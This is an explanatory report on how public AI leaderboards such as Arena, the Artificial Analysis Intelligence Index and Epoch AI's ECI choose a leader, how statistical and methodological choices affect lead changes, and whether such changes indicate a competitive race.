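# How often first place changes on public AI leaderboards, and what that says about a race

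## What AI leaderboards rank and why changes of leader are read as a sign of a race

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by score, highest first. A model here is a trained program, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 5.5, that takes a request, usually in text, and produces an answer, a piece of code or a series of actions. The company or laboratory that makes a model is its provider. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. A provider usually has several models out at once, so it can fill several rows of the same table. In late November 2026, three versions of Google's Gemini 4 held the top three places on Arena, the best-known leaderboard, according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

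Arena ranks models by votes. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two models side by side, and picks the better answer. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. A statistical method turns all the votes into one Arena score per model, and only the differences between these scores are meaningful. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the academic paper on the platform, argues that fresh questions from real users reflect everyday use better than a fixed exam does.

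The other kind of ranking is the composite index, which combines results on many tests into one number per model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, builds its Intelligence Index from nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many tests on a single scale. Epoch AI likens the ECI to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. A highly specialised model can therefore score low even if it is very good at its specialty.

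These rankings often have different leaders, so "the leading model" always means the leader on a particular ranking. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI, lists Anthropic first on Arena in March 2026. On the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released that same month, scores more than two points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Epoch AI. Arena's own tables also differ. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh for text but first for front-end web development and for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools), according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese digest of Arena's tables.

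### Arena's history

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), published on 3 May of that year by the research collective LMSYS, presented the first leaderboard. It ranked nine models using some 4,700 votes collected over about a week. First place went to vicuna-13b, which LMSYS itself had made by further training Meta's LLaMA. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a separate website for the project, which soon became known as LMArena. In April 2025 the team founded a company to run it and promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". In the same announcement, LMArena admitted that its business model was unsettled but pointed to AI companies as buyers of neutral evaluations, so it expected to sell services to the companies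 it ranks. Investors later put in $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, when it counted more than 5 million users a month. By June The Next Web (2026) was calling its leaderboard the "de facto scorecard" for frontier models, the most capable ones of their day.

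### Lead changes, provider changes and turnover

Counting changes of leader requires a few terms, illustrated here with an invented example. Suppose two providers, Alder and Birch, compete on a ranking that opens on 1 January.

| Date | Model in first place | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Alder 1 | Alder |
| 31 January | Birch 1 | Birch |
| 20 February | Birch 2 | Birch |
| 11 April | Alder 2 | Alder |
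| 30 June (count ends) | Alder 2 | Alder |

A **lead change** happens when a different model takes first place. Three happen here, on 31 January, 20 February and 11 April. A **provider change** is a lead change in which first place passes to a different provider. Only two of the three are provider changes, because on 20 February one Birch model replaced another in first place.

**Lead length** is the number of days that a model or provider stays in first place. Alder 1 led for 30 days, Birch 1 for 20 and Birch 2 for 50, so Birch as a provider led for 70 consecutive days. Alder 2 had led for 80 days when the count stopped, so its final lead length is not yet known. **Turnover** is the number of changes in a given period, which here is three lead changes, or two provider changes, in 180 days.

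Something similar happened on Arena in autumn 2026. According to 杨, Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September, Gemini 4 Argon replaced it four days later, and Gemini 4 Carbon replaced Argon on 29 October. Only the change from Claude to Gemini moved first place between rival companies, since the later one replaced one Google model with another. A headline about two new leaders in five weeks would still be fair.

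### From a change of leader to a race

Journalists and researchers regularly treat changes like these as evidence about competition. When Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on Arena in March 2024, Willison (2024) wrote in *The king is dead* that it had taken a year "for anyone else to catch up". As part of its evidence that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", Stanford HAI notes that they have "traded places at the top" several times since early 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had led the ECI for about a year, far longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* then concluded that "competition has gotten much fiercer".

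Getting from the table to a conclusion about a race takes four steps:

1. Scores reflect capability: a model with a higher score can do more, or do it better.
2. Ranks reflect scores: the model in first place really does score higher than the one below it.
3. Lead changes reflect rivals overtaking each other: a new name at the top means that one provider has passed another.
4. Overtaking reflects a race: providers pass each other because each is hurrying to get ahead of the rest.

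Every one of these steps can fail.

A score can rise without a matching rise in capability. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, in which case the ECI overstates what those models can do. Similarly, Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena, which ranks models by votes, may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

Ranks can rest on score differences too small to be meaningful. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. A later table from Epoch AI has them in the opposite order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.00. Epoch AI estimates all its scores together, so an old model's score can change when results for other models are added. Each score also has a confidence interval, the range of scores compatible with the data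 at a stated level of confidence. The interval runs from about 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5 and from about 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the data don't show which model was ahead, and a count of lead changes would depend on the day the table was downloaded.

A leaderboard can change leader without one developer having just overtaken another, even when the difference in scores is large and real. The date of the change depends on when the people who run the ranking get access to a model and list it, which may be well after its public release or somewhat before. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before Arena existed, but it was missing from the first leaderboard, so vicuna-13b led. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added GPT-4 a week later, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), dated 25 May, lists it first.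 Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced a leader that Google had so far opened only to selected users.

Inferring a race from a change of leader is the hardest step to check, because it depends on the companies' motives. Google's Gemini 3 came out in mid-November 2025 and went to the top of Arena, as Invezz (2025) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to Fortune (2025), he promised in the memo to release a new model within a week or so that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and Epoch AI scores it about a third of a point above Gemini 3 Pro. In this case, OpenAI seems to have been responding to a rival.

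But Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months" and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. Simo had an obvious interest in not making the company seem rattled. Still, OpenAI also said that outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which Kahn points out would mean it was finished before the memo. If so, OpenAI cannot have built the model in response to Gemini 3. Gemini 3 may have affected the launch, since Simo did say that the code red helped with the release. It certainly changed what else the company worked on, because Altman delayed several other projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. That shift, which no leaderboard recorded, is the best evidence of a race in this episode.

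### Three meanings of "race"

Part of the trouble is the word itself, which people use for at least three different things.

Sometimes a change of leader just reflects fast progress. Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. Progress like that doesn't require a rival. If there were only one provider and it improved its model every month, the leading model would change twelve times a year without any change of provider.

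A change of leader can also mean that competitors are close together. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 on Arena, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481, a spread of 22 points. Companies can be this close whether the field is moving slowly or quickly, and closeness is not obviously bad. Willison called it "reassuring" that a company other than OpenAI had the best models, since users gain from a choice of strong vendors.

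"Race" can also mean that companies are hurrying because of each other, speeding up or cutting something out in response to what their rivals do or might do. The word is best kept for this meaning, since "fast progress" and "close competition" already describe the others. Leaderboards are worst at detecting this kind of race. Scores can show speed and closeness, but not why a company released a model in December rather than February. Evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, such as memos, testimony, or a record of what the company postponed.

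People concerned with AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, worry that competing companies will rush each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company shortens its safety testing to release sooner, and the others feel pressure to do the same to keep up. They all end up doing less safety work than they would have liked, and their relative positions hardly change. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The stakes grow as the systems become more powerful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an all-out race to build AI far beyond human ability would leave less time to work out how to control such a system, and would draw money and people away from research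 on that problem.

Economists have modeled the idea formally, with differing results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which a disaster would hurt both of two competing firms. The firms race forever when the risk is low and do not race at all when it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

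*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose, over repeated rounds, between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better but could end badly. It tested whether people respond mainly to the size of the risk, their own willingness to take risks, or their position in the race, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. Pairs of volunteers are very different from companies with boards, lawyers and regulators. But if companies react similarly, a public leaderboard that shows them every week who is behind could add to the pressure as well as reflect it.

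## How votes become a first place on Arena

Arena determines first place in its text table with a statistical fit to votes. On 22 November 2026, it counted 9.2 million votes across 427 models. Each vote records only that one person preferred one answer to another on one question. Arena turns these votes into a ranking through a series of calculations, and several choices in those calculations can change which model comes first.

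### From a prompt to a vote

Arena's *How It Works* calls the anonymous comparisons battle mode. A visitor who can't choose between the two answers can call a tie. Visitors can also compare two named models side by side, but only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, allows new and leading models to come up in pairings more often than others. A model joins the table once it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. If some of those votes date from anonymous testing before release, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

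Arena pairs models unevenly, so some matchups collect far more votes than others. Since July 2025, it has corrected for this by giving less weight to battles of more common kinds, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gets around this by estimating every competitor's strength at the same time. Each AI model gets one score. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores, d:

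P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%. Models that have never been matched against each other can still be compared through their results against shared opponents.

To find the scores, a computer looks for the set that makes the actual votes most probable. Suppose A beat B in w votes, lost in l and tied in t, and let p be the probability of A winning under some trial set of scores. This pair then adds the following amount to the total, known as the log-likelihood:

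(2w + t) · log p + (2l + t) · log(1 − p)

The computer adds up these amounts for all pairs, using the weights for common and rare matchups, and adjusts the scores until the total is as large as possible.

The 2s are there because of ties, which the original Bradley–Terry model can't handle. Huang, Shen and colleagues explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) that Arena counts every win or loss twice and every tie as one win plus one loss. This brings scores closer together. In an invented example with 40 wins for A, 36 for B and 24 ties, A gets 104 wins out of 200, or 52%, which is a score lead of about 14 points. Without the ties, A would have 40 wins out of 76 and a lead of about 18 points.

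Until December 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Elo suits people, whose form changes over time. LMSYS, which then ran the site, announced the switch to Bradley–Terry in a *Chatbot Arena* update that month. News reports still often call the results "Elo scores".

Arena also takes its scale from chess, multiplying the fitted strengths by 400 and adding 1,000. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the overall level is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues report that Arena set that level by fixing an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

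Descriptions of the scale don't always make clear whether the formula uses powers of 10, as in chess, or of the mathematical constant e (about 2.718). A 400-point lead would mean a 91% chance of winning with powers of 10, but only 73% with powers of e. Arena's published margins of error indicate that it uses powers of 10. For a model with about 4,300 votes, Arena's table gives a margin of 10 points either way, which is roughly what powers of 10 imply, while powers of e would imply about 24.

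### Gemini 4 Carbon against Gemini 4 Argon

In mid-November 2026, two Google models led the text table. The scores and votes below appear in both Arena's table and IT之家's weekly digest.

| Rank | Model | Provider | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
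| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon gives it an expected win rate of 50.6% in battles between the two, counting a tie as half a win. Even OpenAI's best model, which was in 23rd place with 1485 points, would be expected to win about 44% of its battles against Carbon.

The figure after each ± is half the width of the 95% confidence interval. If Arena collected many fresh sets of votes and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score the model would get from unlimited votes. Until July 2025, Arena computed its intervals by bootstrapping, which means it drew random samples from the existing votes, refitted the scores to each sample, and measured how much the scores varied. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same answer much faster.

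These intervals show whether Carbon's lead is distinguishable from zero. Each half-width equals 1.96 standard errors (a standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance), which fits the sample output in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software. If the errors in the two scores are roughly independent, the half-width for the gap is the square root of 10² + 5², or about 11.2. The gap is therefore 4 points, give or take 11, so the interval runs from Argon leading by 7 to Carbon leading by 15 and easily includes zero. The votes give odds of roughly three to one that Carbon is really ahead, which is weak evidence.

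More votes would narrow the interval, but slowly. To distinguish a 4-point gap from chance, both models would need a margin of error of just under 3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of 3 on the same table, with 84,375 votes, about twenty times as many as Carbon. Argon joined the table on 30 September and had about 21,000 votes six and a half weeks later. At that pace it would need about half a year to get as many votes as Opus 4.6. A lead this small could easily end before there were enough votes to tell whether it was real.

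A week later, Arena had Carbon at 1527 and Argon at 1520, so the gap had gone from 4 points to 7.

The handling of ties also affects the top scores. Arena calculates another version of the table without ties, in which the top two Google models score 1550 and 1547. Nearly a quarter of the leader's votes were ties, so this version uses 3,309 of them instead of 4,273. The order stays the same in this case, but the leading scores rise by more than 20 points.

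### Shared first places and rank spreads

Arena has had two ways of ranking models whose intervals overlap. Under the older rule, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals were entirely above its own, so several models could share a rank.

In mid-October 2025, for example, four models from three companies were in first place for text, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*:

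| Rank | Model | Provider | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1451 | 54,137 |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | Anthropic | 1446 | 21,340 |
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Anthropic | 1445 | 6,312 |
| 1 | GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 1441 | 14,644 |
| 2 | ChatGPT-4o | OpenAI | 1440 | 40,052 |

The last two rows show that, under this rule, a model can share first place partly because it has fewer votes. GPT-4.5 Preview and ChatGPT-4o were only one point apart, but GPT-4.5 Preview had far fewer votes, so its interval was wide enough to overlap the leader's. With more votes and the same score, it would probably have dropped to second.

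Arena has since dropped shared ranks. Each model now gets a rank of its own, in order of score, and beside it a "rank spread" with the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. Arena defines the two ends like this:

- **Best rank:** one plus the number of models whose interval starts above the top of this model's interval.
- **Worst rank:** one plus the number of models whose interval ends above the bottom of this model's interval.

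Carbon's interval in mid-November ran from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval started above 1536, so Carbon's best rank was first. Two other models, Argon and Muse Wonder, had intervals ending above 1516, so Carbon's worst rank was third. Arena treats models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

The old rule allowed ties, so in October 2025 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could all truthfully say they had a model in first place. The new rule always produces exactly one leader, even if the lead is a fraction of a point. Anyone counting lead changes has to choose one of these rules, and the choice can change the count even though the votes are the same.

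Two models' intervals can also overlap when the gap between their scores is distinguishable from zero. Meta's Muse Wonder has a spread that includes first place, but a direct test of the gaps puts it behind two Google models. Carbon was 15 points ahead, with a margin of about 12, and Argon was 11 ahead, with a margin of about 8. The test slightly favors the leaders, since a model at the top of a long list has probably had some luck with its votes. Even so, the data showed much more clearly that Google was ahead than which of its models was.

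### Style control

People tend to like long, neatly laid out answers, whether or not the content is better. Arena tries to separate this preference from content quality with an adjustment called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced.

The method adds a few extra terms to the Bradley–Terry fit, almost as though length and formatting were competitors with strengths of their own. For each battle it measures how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length is measured in tokens, the chunks of text that language models work with. The difference enters the fit as a proportion:

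(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

An extra 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). LMSYS puts these differences on a common scale, and the fit then estimates how much each one sways voters. A model's score measures its success after the fit has accounted for style.

Length mattered most by far. Its coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Several models moved many places as a result. xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to 10th.

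ChatGPT-4o kept first place overall. On a subset of harder prompts, it had led alone, but applying the adjustment to the same votes left it tied for first with two other companies' models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The adjusted ranking may be no more accurate than the original. LMSYS points out that its analysis is observational, meaning it did not ask models for longer and shorter versions of the same answer and compare the votes. A longer answer may be better, for instance because it works through the reasoning in a maths problem. The adjustment could then remove credit the model deserved. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to find out.

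The right adjustment can also depend on what the models are being used for. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 joined the search leaderboard in August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry fit the default there, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

### How the order can move without a new model

Arena keeps revising which votes it counts and how it counts them, and every revision changes the scores of models that have been on the site for months. Its changelog lists many of these revisions.

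Arena filters out some votes. In July 2025, it strengthened two of its filters. One discards most repeats of very common prompts, about 10% of all votes. The other discards conversations in which the user tries to get a model to say what it is, less than 4% of votes. In September, Arena added a filter for people whose voting patterns were so unusual that they seemed to be clicking arbitrarily. In January 2026, a new data pipeline applied the filters more consistently to past votes. Arena reported only minimal changes to the rankings, but warned that models with few votes could see larger swings. A model that has just taken first place usually has few votes.

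Other revisions add votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. It started counting votes from these battles on 12 May, and planned to add the earlier votes over the following month. The prompts in these battles were longer and harder than usual, and more of them were about coding. A model that is good at hard coding questions could therefore gain points because the mix of questions had changed.

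The new votes were also biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the voter had just been chatting to. Arena corrected for both as it did for style, by adding a term for each to the fit.

Arena sometimes revises the scores of just one model. Claude Fable 5 joined most of Arena's leaderboards on 10 June 2026. On 12 July, Arena replaced the model's scores for coding, images, documents and search with new ones based only on votes from 1 July onwards. Arena did not explain why in its log, and it did not replace the text score.

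The log doesn't show whether any of these revisions changed which model was first. But a count of lead changes taken from saved copies of the table will mix new models overtaking old ones with old models moving because Arena changed its method. Recalculating the whole history with one method would avoid this. Arena has published its ranking code but only some of the votes, so outsiders can't do the full recalculation.

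### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many hand-picked votes someone would have to delete to put a different model first.

Trying every possible combination would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and take the leader and its closest rival.
2. For each vote, use a formula to estimate how much the gap between the two would shrink without it.
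3. Delete the votes with the largest estimated effect.
4. Fit the model again to the remaining votes and check whether the order has really changed.

Because of the last step, every reported reversal is real. But the method can miss some reversals, since votes that seem to matter little individually may matter a lot together, so a ranking that passes the test could still be fragile.

The researchers applied the method to public sets of votes from Arena and its specialised leaderboards, and to MT-bench, a separate test with a fixed set of questions. In some of these datasets, an AI model, rather than people, judged the answers. For comparison, they also applied it to basketball and tennis results.

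| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
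| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Deleting two votes on Chatbot Arena was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. In both votes, one of those versions had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for programming projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's as clearly better both times. The voters may have had reasons for preferring the weaker model's answers, or they may have clicked the wrong button. Since both versions of GPT-4 came from OpenAI, the swap would have counted as a lead change but not as a provider change.

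Accounting for confidence intervals makes first place only somewhat harder to change. Under Arena's old rule for shared ranks, it took 29 deleted votes (0.05% of the total) instead of 2 to change which models were in first place.

First place on MT-bench was much harder to change. Claude v1 replaced GPT-4 at the top only after 92 human votes, almost 3% of the total, were deleted. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, mostly graduate students, while Arena lets anyone ask questions and vote.

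That may be part of it, but the size of the gaps between competitors probably matters more. MT-bench compared only six models, so the top was less crowded. The basketball results support this, since 17 games out of almost 110,000 decided which team came first, even though nobody votes on who won a basketball game. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed GPT-4 from the Chatbot Arena data, it took 38 deletions to unseat the leader instead of 2, although the voters and questions were of the same kind as before.

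The percentages make the rankings look more fragile than they are, because most of the votes in the total don't involve the leader. All the votes that Huang and colleagues needed to delete on Chatbot Arena involved at least one of the two models that changed places. For Carbon and Argon in November 2026, a rough calculation with the Bradley–Terry formula suggests that deleting about 50 of Carbon's wins would have closed the 4-point gap. Those wins make up about 0.0005% of all votes on the text leaderboard, but more than 1% of the votes involving Carbon.

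A worst-case deletion also doesn't show how likely such a change is, because the two votes were picked from 57,477 for their effect on the ranking. Huang and colleagues tested random deletions by removing 1% of the votes, about 575, a hundred times. The leader on Chatbot Arena stayed the same in 77 of the trials, and the leader never changed on any of the other rankings.

The leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, but this is weak evidence of a secure lead, because deleting 1% of the votes at random disturbs the scores only about a tenth as much as collecting a new set would. For such a small disturbance to change the leader almost a quarter of the time, the gap between the two GPT-4 versions must have been less than a tenth of its standard error. Ordinary noise, without any worst case, could therefore have put either version first in a new set of 57,477 votes, with nearly equal chances.

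The worst case is a warning about changes that are not random, such as filters that remove particular kinds of votes and new sources of votes that bring in particular kinds of questions. Arena's filter for repeated prompts removes about 10% of all votes, thousands of times the share that separated the two versions of GPT-4. A change to a filter like that could produce a new leader, depending on which models' wins it removes.

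## How composite indexes choose a leader

Composite indexes rank models by test results, so filtering votes can't change their leader. But the people who run an index choose the tests, how much each one counts, and which versions of a model can compete. Any of these choices can change which model is first.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis scores each model on nine tests and takes a weighted average. In version 5.0.1, introduced in November 2026, four categories each count for a quarter of the total. The tests and weights below come from its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

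| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Work through long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across office software | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
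| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs by typing commands | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out tasks from scientific research | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without guessing wrongly | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 1,000 | 10% |

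The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores of one model, Mistral Large 4, as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Their average is about 26, which is the model's score on the index.

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model, but other AI models do much of the grading. For AA-Briefcase, it uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce the risk that a judge favors models from its own family. On four other tests, which together make up 45% of the index, the only AI judge is an OpenAI model. Judges on those tests mostly check answers against a key or a list of criteria, which leaves less room for favoritism than judging style.

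AA-Briefcase also compares models in pairs, much as Arena does. Artificial Analysis turns the results into a rating, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a test score between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points adds 0.05 to the test score and 0.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model joins, so that later arrivals don't change old totals. The drawback is that two models' totals can depend on ratings from different dates.

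Artificial Analysis usually announces scores as whole numbers with no margin of error. The number of tasks gives a rough idea of how big the margin might be. Each CritPt problem is worth a quarter of a point on the index, so reliably solving four more would raise a model's total by one point. On HLE-Diamond, the same gain would take 100 more correct answers.

Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks but counts for 15% of the index. For a model that passes half of them, chance in which tasks were included could produce a standard error of about 6 percentage points, or 0.9 points on the index. The uncertainty in the gap between two models is smaller, since both do the same tasks. Even so, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

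### What happens when the tests change

Artificial Analysis introduced nine versions of its index in 2026, four of them in September. It changes the tests mainly because the leading models eventually get nearly all the questions right, and their scores are then too close to separate them. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below after Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in January.

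Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its index on 4 September. It said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, but decided not to wait longer because models were improving so quickly. It doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, to 40%, to make the index harder to game.

Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In September, it had 51 on version 4.3. The score fell because the tests had become harder, so a chart with both numbers would wrongly suggest that the model had become much worse in a few weeks.

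A new version of an index can also change which model leads. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index. Later the same month, the two tied at 53 on version 4.3, which replaced two tests that had made up 15% of the index. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 59.1% to 52.0% on the new version of Terminal-Bench, a gap worth 0.7 points overall, and also did better on AutomationBench-AA. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a scientific coding test, and would have kept its lead if those two tests had carried more weight.

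Version 5.0, which followed in October, was a bigger change, with new or replacement tests making up half the index. One was the hard subset of CritPt. To create it, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. This couldn't change the order of those seven models on the test, but it widened the gaps between their scores. A difference of two problems is about 3 percentage points on a test of 70 and 5 on a test of 40. The same difference in physics ability therefore affects the overall ranking more.

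### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates the ECI with a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty at the same time, instead of setting weights by hand. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the basic method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its safety researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI controls the index.

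In July 2026, the ECI covered 168 models and more than 50 tests. Few models have scores on every test, so the method relies on overlaps in which tests they share. If models A and B both have scores on a coding test, and B and C both have scores on a maths test, then A and C can be compared through B even though they have no test in common.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a test:

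expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, and D is the test's difficulty. The curve has the same shape as in the Bradley–Terry model, with a test in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The extra term, s, is the test's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21.

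| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A steep test like ARC-AGI separates models well if they are close to its level. Models far above or below that level score near 100% or 0%, so their scores give little evidence of which is better. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, fall between 10% and 90%.

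Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, while Epoch AI combines its own results with scores reported by test makers and by the companies that built the models. A company's choice of which results to publish can therefore affect its models' scores.

### How the ECI gets its intervals

The ECI's intervals come from repeating the fit with many plausible values:

1. The program starts by treating all capabilities and difficulties within a very wide range as equally likely.
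2. It draws thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, favoring those that fit the test results best.
3. It rescales each combination so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.
4. It averages each model's values to get its ECI. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

The result is a 90% credible interval, which means that if the statistical model is right, there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. Arena uses 95% intervals, so the two aren't directly comparable.

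Because of step 3, the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty, and every other interval shows how far a model is from those two. Models well above GPT-5 share some of this uncertainty, because a change in the scale moves them all together. Overlapping intervals can therefore exaggerate the doubt about which model is ahead. Counting how often each model leads across the thousands of combinations would be better.

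In July 2026, Epoch AI's tables gave GPT-5 an interval of about 147 to 156, even though its score was fixed at 150. In data from 1 September, GPT-5 had no interval, and the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro had shrunk from about 12 points wide to 6. Much of the earlier width probably came from uncertainty about the scale.

Epoch AI ignores the intervals when it names a leader. The model with the highest ECI is first, however small its lead.

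### Why old scores change

When Epoch AI adds results, it re-estimates every model's score and every test's difficulty. For example, if several strong new models do badly on a test, the test's estimated difficulty may rise. An older model that did well on that test then gains points without being retested.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro 159.35 points in an early table, 161.29 in July and 161.71 in September. Its closest rival, Claude Fable 5, rose from 161.00 in July to 162.48 in September, which moved it from just behind GPT-5.5 Pro to just ahead. As a result, OpenAI kept first place after Fable 5's release on 9 June according to the July data, but lost it to Anthropic that day according to the September data.

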